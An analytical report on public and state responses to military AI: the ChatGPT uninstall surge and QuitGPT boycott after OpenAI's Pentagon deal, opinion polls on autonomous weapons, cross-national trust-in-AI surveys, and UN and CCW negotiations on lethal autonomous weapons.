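A rise of 295% means that almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but it does not show what share of users left. The average over several days is more useful: daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March were three times their level in the previous 30 days. If, for example, one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, four days at triple that rate would remove 12 users in 1,000 instead of 4, so the protest would have led an extra 0.8% of users to delete the app. Some of them may have continued to use the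 website.

The 13% fall in downloads on Saturday followed a 14% rise on Friday, so it only returned them to about Thursday's level (1.14 × 0.87 = 0.99). By Sunday, downloads were about 6% below Thursday's level. The 13% fall in daily users probably came partly from people who use ChatGPT mainly for work or school and take Saturday off. Lee also reports that daily users were only 2% down on the previous week.

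Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days (1.37 × 1.51 = 2.07), and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Sensor Tower and Appfigures, which both track apps, found a clear surge, but neither can measure it exactly. Appfigures estimated Saturday's rise at 88%, compared with Sensor Tower's 51%, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. Appfigures also estimated that Claude overtook ChatGPT in US downloads on Saturday, two days earlier than in Sensor Tower's estimate.

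ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. On Monday 2 March, daily users worldwide rose by 3% for ChatGPT and 10% for Claude. If the 60-to-1 ratio held for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many users that day as Claude.

The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. They counted people who shared a message or registered on the campaign's website as well as those who cancelled a subscription. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News, so even if all 1.5 million had left, it would have lost less than 0.2% of them.

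### Did the effect last?

ChatGPT uninstalls stayed unusually high for at least two months. Futurism reported Sensor Tower estimates that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Part of that increase came from ChatGPT's growth, since its monthly users rose by 62% over roughly the same period. Allowing for that growth, the average user was about three times as likely to delete the app in March as a year earlier (5.13 ÷ 1.62) and about 1.4 times as likely in April (2.32 ÷ 1.62).

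The total number of users still rose. ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* later reported more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI had reportedly hoped to reach a billion earlier in the year. Competition slowed growth, and the boycott may have too, but nobody has estimated by how much.

ChatGPT's market share also fell, but the decline began long before the Pentagon agreement. In February, Fortune (2026) reported figures from the app-tracking company Apptopia that put ChatGPT's share at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a Sensor Tower estimate of 46.4% for the end of May and described this as ChatGPT's first fall below 50%. The two companies must define the market differently, so Sensor Tower's higher figure is not evidence of a recovery. Apptopia's data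 shows only that ChatGPT was already losing share before the boycott.

Most people who tried Claude kept using ChatGPT. According to The Daily Star's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users, data shows*, American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in the first quarter of 2026 spent on average 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later. One in 20 of them may have quit while the rest carried on as before, or many may have cut back slightly. Claude had 56 million monthly app users worldwide that spring, more than seven times as many as a year earlier, but ChatGPT gained far more users over the same period.

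These figures would not reveal a small group who gave up AI altogether, because new users would outnumber them. But the protesters' own advice suggests that most of them did not want to give up AI. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users posting guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude. These users held the contract against one company, but it did not turn them against AI in general, since they still trusted a competitor's AI enough to use it.

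### What were people objecting to?

The boycott does not clearly show that customers opposed military AI. The war on Iran began on the same Saturday that uninstalls jumped. People who switched to Claude that day moved to a company that had served the Pentagon for longer and accepted most military uses. Few users could have known that weekend about Claude's role in the strikes, but Claude remained popular after the press reported it.

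Google was not part of the dispute, although it had also held a Pentagon AI contract since 2025. US downloads of its chatbot, Gemini, rose by 9% at the end of February, compared with a usual average daily rise of 2%. A rise that small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people avoided every chatbot company with military customers.

Surveillance may have mattered as much as weapons. Anthropic had refused both, so the download figures don't show how much each issue mattered. Surveillance is the more personal threat for an American chatbot user, who will probably never face an autonomous weapon but has told ChatGPT about their health, work and family. OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance first, which suggests that it saw this as the most pressing complaint.

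Party politics also influenced customers. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that some people said they left ChatGPT because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated $25 million to a political fund that supports Trump. Trump's attack on Anthropic may have made Claude more appealing to his opponents. Others disliked how OpenAI had behaved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported Anthropic's position shortly before he signed with the Pentagon, and he later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

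Claude was also gaining users for ordinary commercial reasons. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January. In February Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT, and Claude rose quickly in the rankings afterwards. Anthropic had also introduced a feature that let people import what another chatbot remembered about them. Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, put Claude's US downloads that week at about 20 times their January level but warned that the defence dispute might not be the only cause.

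The sharp one-day rise in ChatGPT uninstalls is still hard to explain without the Pentagon agreement, since advertising and new features would have drawn people away more gradually. Claude's later growth is much weaker evidence of a protest. To find out why people switched, researchers would have had to survey a random sample of people who deleted ChatGPT and compare them with people who kept it.

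### Protests by technology workers

Technology workers protested against military contracts long before customers did. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen employees resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

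The protest changed what Google did but did not stop the programme. Palantir and other contractors took over, and Project Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, which recommended targets in Iran. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

The 4,000 signatories were a small part of Google's workforce and may not have represented AI workers more broadly. In 2019 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals. Most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and were more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose. That year Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers from several countries, who overwhelmingly opposed their field working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to military logistics. The public made a similar distinction in the nine-country survey by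 Jungherr and colleagues. Both surveys of professionals predate ChatGPT and the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, so opinion may have shifted since.

Campaigns against Israeli contracts have been more about who the customer is. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Google employees held sit-ins against it in April 2024, and the company fired about 50 people. Microsoft employees campaigned against sales to the Israeli military, and some lost their jobs. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit had used its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Because Microsoft acted on the newspaper's evidence, it is unclear how much the employees' campaign influenced the decision.

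Many of these protesters objected to what Israel was doing in Gaza and would also have objected to providing its army with ordinary data storage. An engineer who would not sell software to Israel might willingly sell it to Ukraine. These campaigns are therefore poor evidence of opposition to AI.

In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, signing in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the Washington appeals court supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. Retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations also filed briefs on Anthropic's side. These groups are unlikely to have shared one view of autonomous weapons. A trade association, for example, may simply fear that the government will punish its own members next.

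Even a few employees can pressure an AI company, because these companies compete fiercely for skilled researchers. But people who build AI have usually decided that it is worth building, so their protests are about which customers and uses are legitimate, and seldom about whether the public should accept AI.

### What did the polls ask?

Customers who deleted an app were self-selected, so polls are a better guide to what Americans in general thought. The polling company Morning Consult ran two. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, paid for a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day before Amodei's public refusal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, paid for a survey of 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March, a week into the Iran war. The table draws on ITIF's *Most Americans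 Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

| Sponsor | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%, must give access 29% |
| ITIF | Is penalising Anthropic government overreach or necessary for national security? (people aware of the dispute) | Overreach 50%, necessary 35% |
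| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Should a human operator have to approve lethal force by a military AI system? | Support 72%, oppose 13% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | What should the government do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons? | Negotiate 41%, ban the company from business in the US 16%, force it to allow them 12%, not sure 31% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Do you trust the federal government not to abuse AI surveillance tools? | A great deal or a fair amount 27%, not much or not at all 60% |

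Large majorities in both polls wanted a person to make the final decision to kill. In the ITIF poll, 79% of respondents did, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. But people who want this can still accept decision-support systems such as Maven.

Support for developing autonomous weapons varied with the poll questions' wording and answer options. In the ITIF poll, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy them, while 49% chose research without deployment. Gallup's 2025 poll offered no such middle option and found 39% in favour of development. When the ITIF question presented research as a defence against enemies who might use the weapons, 71% agreed with it.

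Opinion on Anthropic itself was less settled. Of the ITIF respondents, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Among those aware of it, 57% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans called the penalties overreach. ITIF's summary also reports that 47% considered them overreach and 29% considered them necessary, apparently among all respondents, many of whom had only just heard of the dispute.

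The March question about a company that refuses left out the obvious response, which is for the government to accept the refusal and buy from another company. "Negotiate limits or safeguards" was the only mild option, so the 41% who chose it may have included people who thought the government should do nothing. The question also didn't name Anthropic.

ITIF's respondents did not single out military AI as a special danger. The poll asked how much six possibilities worried them, and the share who were "very concerned" hardly varied:

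- 56% about AI spreading misinformation
- 54% about weapons that select and fire on targets by themselves
- 54% about secret tracking of what people do online
- 54% about errors in military situations with no human to intervene
- 53% about mass surveillance of Americans by the government
- 53% about other nations using military AI against the United States

The margin of error is two points, so these six figures are practically equal. People who worry about AI may worry about all of it, or may choose "very concerned" for anything that sounds bad. The list also left out everyday worries such as losing a job, so it cannot show how military AI ranks among all the reasons people distrust AI.

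Neither poll included a question about whether the dispute had changed how people saw or used civilian AI. The two polls also had no identical questions, so comparing them cannot show whether the start of the war changed opinion.

### Should companies or governments set the limits?

A serious argument against Anthropic's position, which even opponents of autonomous weapons could accept, is that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. If suppliers decide which lawful operations their products may support, a few executives gain power over national defence that nobody gave them. Rules may also differ between companies, and commanders need to know before a battle that their software will do what they ask. The appeals court majority reasoned similarly when it held that balancing the risks was a job for the President and the Secretary of War.

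Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier remaining essential to military operations while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

The facts in Lin's ruling weaken this argument in Anthropic's case. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the terms technically. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The appeals court's majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use the old version forever. That is a reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a weaker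 reason to stop contractors from using Claude, and it does not justify barring them from dealing with Anthropic in work unrelated to defence, as Hegseth's original announcement did.

Much of the disagreement concerns what "lawful" covers. If the law already forbade everything that Anthropic feared, its restrictions would not have limited the Pentagon any further. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, an agency might lawfully buy scattered records about millions of people, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life. In such a case, a promise to obey the law lets the officials who want to use the system decide whether to use it.

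The public seems reluctant to trust either side with that decision. In the ITIF poll, 67% said companies have a responsibility to limit how others use their products, even if the government disagrees. But when asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, only 14% chose AI companies and 14% the military, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board and 25% were not sure. Many people who wanted companies to be able to refuse the Pentagon may have wanted a check on the government more than company control. Congress could provide that check by passing laws that limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits would apply to every supplier, and voters could hold members of Congress responsible for them.

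## How does trust in AI differ between regions, and does military use explain it?

Americans boycotted ChatGPT over an American military contract, but large international surveys do not suggest that military use also explains why some countries trust AI less than others. If it did, trust should be lowest where armed forces have used AI against people, or where the public sympathises most with the victims. Instead, people in Nigeria, India and Egypt are much more willing to trust AI than people in Finland, Japan and Germany, and what they hope to gain from it explains this better than war does. However, the surveys leave out Gaza, Iran, Yemen and Ukraine, where any effect of war should be strongest.

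### Who answered the surveys

The survey covering the most countries is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Its 48,340 respondents in 47 countries answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of these, 46% were willing to trust AI, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal data, while 72% at least moderately accepted its use. The share willing to trust AI was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced economies.

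Online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach educated people in cities. Of the Indian respondents, 87% had a university degree, as did 82% of the Egyptians and 78% of the Nigerians, compared with 31% of the Germans. Although graduates trust AI more than other people do, the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remained when the researchers controlled for age and education. These controls make it fairer to compare Indian graduates with German graduates, but they can't show what Indians without internet access think.

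Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, avoided much of this problem. Their survey for the Pew Research Center covered 25 countries in the first half of 2025 and interviewed people in person in ten of them, including India, Nigeria and Kenya. In India, only 14% had heard a lot about AI, and fewer than half had heard at least a little. When asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 16% of Indians were more excited than concerned, 19% were more concerned than excited, 39% felt both equally, and about a quarter gave no answer. The online survey, in which 76% of Indians were willing to trust AI, sampled a much smaller and more confident part of the country.

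Pew's results also show a less clear divide between rich and poor countries. About half of Americans, Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes distrust as "almost entirely concentrated" in the English-speaking developed world. Yet the countries least willing to trust AI in the Melbourne survey were Finland, Japan, the Czech Republic and Germany. Trust is high in much of Africa and Asia across the surveys, but rich countries rank differently depending on the question.

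Neither Pew nor the Melbourne researchers asked about military AI, and both finished before the Iran war. Their results are therefore only an indirect test of whether earlier wars affected trust.

### Do hopes explain more than income?

Income alone can't explain why people in poorer countries trust AI more, because within countries the relationship is reversed. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes trusted AI more. Edelman, a public relations company, also found a divide by income in a survey of five countries (Fortune, 2025).

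Expected benefits fit both patterns. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* found that 82% of people in emerging economies reported benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. In it, Gillespie suggests that AI offers people in emerging economies greater relative benefits and matters more to their countries' development. Ipsos' 30-country *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* similarly found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people expected it to help the economy.

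People may also compare AI with different alternatives. Someone who lives hours from the nearest doctor may welcome medical advice from a chatbot, while a Finn with a good local clinic has less to gain and more to lose. None of these surveys tested this explanation, and people who already like AI may simply expect more from it. But the same belief in benefits was the best predictor of support for military AI in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. Only about 5% of the variation in support in that survey was between countries.

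### Trust in institutions at home

Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to compare possible influences on trust in AI. Views of institutions were the strongest predictor, followed by benefits. The institutional measure covered whether people thought current laws and safeguards were adequate, and whether they were confident that companies, governments and others would use AI in the public interest. This result is partly circular, because expecting companies to use AI well is close to trusting AI. The researchers also warn that their data cannot establish causes.

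A measure of trust that does not mention AI is a better test. Edelman (2026) averages the shares of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations, and the results range from 80% in China and the United Arab Emirates to 38% in Japan. Across the 24 countries in both Edelman's survey and the Melbourne survey, this average correlates at about 0.8 with willingness to trust AI (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among the 14 advanced economies alone, the correlation is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. General trust may therefore help explain why trust in AI is higher in the Emirates than in Japan, but it does little to explain why it is higher in Spain than in Germany.

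The table compares willingness to trust AI in the Melbourne survey with the share of people in Pew's survey who trusted each government or the European Union to regulate AI effectively.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Trust own country to regulate it | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| India | 76% | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
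| Turkey | 56% | 60% | 36% | 23% | 32% |
| Israel | 51% | 72% | 54% | 70% | 22% |
| United States | 41% | 44% | 43% | – | 13% |
| Germany | 32% | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |

Germans mostly trust their government to regulate AI but do not trust AI itself, while Nigerians mostly trust AI but not their government to regulate it. Across the 23 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two kinds of trust is only about 0.2, and it disappears when India is excluded. People who trust their government to regulate AI may be relying on it to restrain a technology they distrust.

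Public opinion also depends on what a government uses AI for. The nine-country survey included six police uses, such as live facial recognition. Jungherr's *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* reports that Americans were the least favourable of the nine publics to police AI, although they were close to the middle on military AI. Chinese respondents were the most favourable to both. Americans seem to worry more about AI that their government could use on them than about AI it uses against foreign enemies.

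### Views of America and China

Pew found that people's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI closely follows their general opinion of that power. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China the figures were 55% and 21%. Across all 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

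These answers measure trust in states and provide little evidence about trust in the technology. Only 23% of Turks trusted the United States to regulate AI, but 56% were willing to trust AI, even though American companies make many of the best-known systems. Turks may like AI but want someone other than the United States to supervise it. Pew's 23% could easily be mistaken for distrust of AI if it were read alone.

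### Did the war in Gaza reduce trust in AI?

Trust in AI was high in several countries where the Palestinian cause is popular, even after reports about the Lavender system in Gaza appeared in April 2024. In interviews that the Melbourne researchers began seven months later, 71% of Egyptians, 62% of Saudis and 56% of Turks were willing to trust AI, compared with an average of 46%. Egyptians and Turks had also condemned American drone strikes more strongly than most other nations in Pew's earlier polls. People in Indonesia and Malaysia, where there were large protests against the war, were among the most excited about AI in the Ipsos survey. If the Lavender reports had turned people against AI, the effect should have been visible in these countries.

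This is evidence against a large effect, but a small one remains possible. The Egyptian respondents were mostly graduates, and they might have trusted AI even more without the war. Many may never have heard of Lavender. In Turkey, pride in the country's successful drone industry could even have raised trust in AI.

Changes over time are more informative than differences between countries, because a country's income and culture change little in two years. Gillespie and colleagues had asked people in 17 of the countries the same questions in late 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Israel was the only one of the 17 to fight a major war of its own between the two surveys, and it used AI in that war. The share of Israelis who considered AI trustworthy fell 16 points, from 68% to 52%, the largest fall in any of the countries. The average fell seven points, from 63% to 56%.

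Average scores from 1 to 7 make Israel look less exceptional:

| Country | AI is trustworthy, 2022 | AI is trustworthy, 2024 | Would rely on AI, 2022 | Would rely on AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Australia | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Germany | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Japan | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| South Africa | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| All 17 countries | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

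Australians' ratings of AI's trustworthiness fell almost as much as Israelis' did, although Australia was at peace. Israelis' willingness to rely on AI fell slightly less than average. The researchers attribute the general decline to experience, since people who began using chatbots found that the chatbots made mistakes. War may have added to the decline in Israel, but a difference this small between separate samples is weak evidence of that.

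In early 2025, 29% of Israelis were more excited than concerned about AI, the highest share of any country in Pew's survey. Even if the war lowered Israelis' opinion of AI, the strikes on Gaza may not have been the reason. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke through a border fence equipped with sensors and remotely controlled guns, which may have made Israelis less willing to depend on such technology. Jewish and Arab citizens see the war very differently, so comparing the two groups would reveal more about its effect than the national average does.

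### The people under attack

Pew, Edelman and the Melbourne researchers did not survey Pakistan, Yemen, Iraq, the Palestinian territories, Lebanon or Iran. Their surveys therefore cannot show whether people who have lived under drone campaigns or AI-assisted bombing trust AI less than others do.

Drones have struck some countries in the Melbourne survey. Yemen's Houthi movement attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022, killing three people. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone mistakenly killed at least 85 villagers in Tudun Biri, in northern Nigeria. A year later, 65% of respondents in the United Arab Emirates and 79% in Nigeria were willing to trust AI, and Nigeria's figure was the highest in the survey. But AI had no known part in choosing either target, and the online sample of mostly urban Nigerians probably included nobody from Tudun Biri. These cases show only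 that trust in AI can be high in a country that has had a deadly drone strike.

The results of a survey in Yemen or Gaza would be hard to predict. Survivors of attacks have the strongest reason to resent military AI, but they may blame Israel or the United States and have no opinion of the software. Many Pakistanis had not heard of the American drone strikes in their country years after they began, and people with little electricity or internet access may know even less about what software an air force uses.

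National averages would not show whether military use explains differences in trust, because Yemen differs from Egypt in far more than its experience of air strikes. A better study would compare places within one country. In Lebanon, for example, it could compare the south, which Israel has bombed heavily, with northern districts that it has mostly spared. People in both places share a currency, a language and a weak national government. The researchers would still have to allow for regional differences in religion and party loyalty, and ask whether respondents knew that AI had been involved. They would also need to find people who had fled, since those who suffered most are often no longer at home.

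### Ukraine

Ukraine is missing from the same three surveys, although it would provide the best test of whether military AI can improve the reputation of civilian AI. Ukrainians depend on drones, some with AI on board, to hold back an invading army, but Russian drones with similar software attack their cities, so both gratitude and fear could affect their opinion of AI. In neighbouring Poland, people were the most favourable to civilian drones in the European survey of 2022, but by late 2024 only 41% were willing to trust AI, the lowest share in any of the 17 emerging economies. If the drones that defended Ukraine impressed Poles, this did not make them unusually trusting of AI. This offers little guidance on Ukrainian opinion, however, because Poles have not had to rely on these weapons to survive. Even high trust in Ukraine would not prove that military AI had improved the reputation of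 civilian AI, since millions of Ukrainians were already using Diia, a government app for documents and services, before the full-scale invasion. A pollster could instead survey the same Ukrainians every few months and check whether their trust in civilian AI rises after successful defences and falls after Russian strikes.

### Stories about armed AI

People who have never seen military AI in use may still know it from films. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23. It described four kinds of story, in which AI gives an army better weapons, rises up against humans, raises doubts about what it means to be human, or becomes a friend or guardian. The story about better weapons was the best known in all four countries and had influenced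 people's thinking the most.

The open-ended answers differed more between countries. French respondents feared losing control of AI, and several quoted a saying attributed to the Renaissance writer Rabelais that science without conscience ruins the soul. American respondents worried about unreliable machines and about what malicious people might do with them. More than a quarter of Indian respondents mentioned popular culture, mostly films such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*, in which machines turn on people. Yet Indian respondents were the most positive about military AI, and some said it would protect the country or save soldiers' lives. Japanese respondents often rejected war altogether, and only one said anything positive about AI weapons.

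These stories don't seem to determine opinion, since Indians watched films about murderous robots and still liked the idea of military AI. When Bode and colleagues asked people how popular culture had influenced their thinking about regulation, 76% of Japanese, 58% of French, 50% of Indian and 42% of American respondents said they did not know. Another 15% of Indian respondents gave unusable answers, some apparently written by AI. The study aimed to explore how people talk about the subject, and the researchers do not claim that its results hold for whole populations.

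Bode and colleagues conclude that attitudes to civilian robots do not necessarily carry over to weapons, because Japan is famous for its affection for robots but its respondents strongly disliked armed ones. The Melbourne survey casts some doubt on this example, because only 28% of Japanese people were willing to trust AI, the second-lowest share of the 47 countries. Affection for friendly cartoon robots is a poor guide to what people think of software that makes decisions, so Japanese attitudes to civilian AI may not have been positive to begin with. In India, by contrast, people were positive about both civilian and military AI, though with only four countries to compare, this could be a coincidence.

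### Does distrust of foreign suppliers change what people use?

People trust companies from their own country more than foreign ones. Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026) puts the difference at 31 percentage points in Canada, 29 in Germany and Japan, 25 in Britain and 17 in China. It was 28 points in Singapore and South Korea and 15 in India, according to Campaign Asia's *Foreign companies lose trust edge as APAC turns inward, Edelman finds*. These figures cover companies of every kind, so they don't measure distrust of foreign AI or any effect of military contracts on it.

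In Japan, such distrust has not stopped American AI products from gaining users, even though the preference for domestic companies there is among the strongest that Edelman measured. Morning Consult found that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of Japanese users in a year, and that trust rose along with use. OpenAI and Google both had Pentagon contracts. Japanese people may prefer a local supplier in principle and still choose the product that works best. The rise in trust could also mean that they are getting used to AI and regaining the willingness to rely on it that they lost between 2022 and 2024.

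Most people in China use Chinese chatbots, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there and the government restricts foreign websites, so this isn't evidence that people have rejected American ones. To find out whether military use drives people to other suppliers, researchers could offer Germans or Indians two equally good chatbots, one American and one domestic, and tell half of them that the American company works for the Pentagon. If more of the informed group chose the domestic chatbot, the American company would have lost customers because of its work for the Pentagon, without any drop in the use of AI.

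## Does military use make it harder for states to agree on AI?

Distrust of a foreign power can stop governments from agreeing on rules, even if it may not stop people from using that country's chatbots. Since 2023 states have signed several declarations on civilian AI and one treaty that covers it. They have no treaty on military AI, and in November 2026 they failed to agree even to start negotiating one on autonomous weapons.

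The use of AI in war could make it easier or harder for states to agree. Voters could demand limits on military AI after a strike such as the one on Minab, or oppose limits on weapons that protect their own soldiers. Rival governments that have seen the weapons work could refuse to give them up for fear that the other side would cheat. Governments could also keep military AI out of civilian agreements, which might make those agreements easier to reach but would leave out some of the most dangerous uses. Rivalry between states explains more of the failure to agree on a treaty than battlefield use does, because the main opponents were already resisting one before AI had much of a role in any war.

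### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols limiting particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs. Its members, now 128 states, began holding expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. They decide by consensus, so one state's objection can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026, leaving open whether it would be binding.

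Most states want binding rules. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have at some point supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. By September 2026, 76 states were also ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. Of these, 70 were members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a majority of its membership. Support was less common among the states that spoke most at the March 2026 session. Of the 26 most active, 13 supported a binding agreement, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Russia spoke more often than any other state.

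The experts adopted their final text in September. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that commissioned the Ipsos polls, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The members then had to decide, at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, whether to begin negotiating.

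Russia blocked the conference's opening session because of a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates had to meet informally all week. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said that many delegations see the EU as hypocritical for condemning the war in Ukraine while saying little about Gaza and Iran. These wars hindered the talks, but the quarrel was about who had started or excused them and had nothing to do with AI.

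*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states weakened the proposal over the week. Most members at first favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the main parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still required states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

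Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and some of the details come from corridor conversations. But Reuters also reported that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, in an article The Jerusalem Post ran as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

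The two largest opponents gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing law on the conduct of war already covers autonomous weapons, and had said earlier that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. States have agreed to draft a text, but any of the 128 can still stop it from becoming law.

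### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly cannot make binding law on weapons, but it decides by majority vote, so states have to show where they stand. Its First Committee, which also includes every member state, votes on each resolution a month or two before the full Assembly does. The table shows the number of states for, against and abstaining in each vote on autonomous weapons.

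| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Voted against in the General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Attendance can explain much of the rise from 152 to 166 states voting in favour. Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024) lists five states, including Botswana and Grenada, whose votes in the full Assembly account for the increase from 161 to 166 in 2024. In the First Committee, support fell slightly for two years, then recovered to 163 in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Three years of war in Ukraine and Gaza, followed by a war in Iran, made little difference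 to the number of states in favour.

Support for the resolutions held steady as their demands grew slightly stronger. The 2024 text created a forum in New York open to all states, including those outside the Convention, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The 2025 text called for the Convention's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

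The most important change came in 2025, when the United States joined the opponents. It also voted against a broader resolution on all military AI, which it had supported in 2024. That resolution proposed only three days of informal discussions in Geneva, and passed by 167 votes to 5. In its explanation, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the United States warned of "centralised control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers. It added that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the reversal to President Trump's view of AI as a race.

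American forces had learned a lot from watching Ukraine by then, but the administration's stated reason would apply just as well to medical AI, and the reversal also followed a change of president. Battlefield experience fits Israel's vote better, since Israel had relied on AI in Gaza and had not voted no before 2025, but it may simply have followed the United States, its main ally. India moved the other way, voting against the resolution in 2023 but neither opposing it nor abstaining in December 2025, seven months after India and Pakistan had attacked each other with drones.

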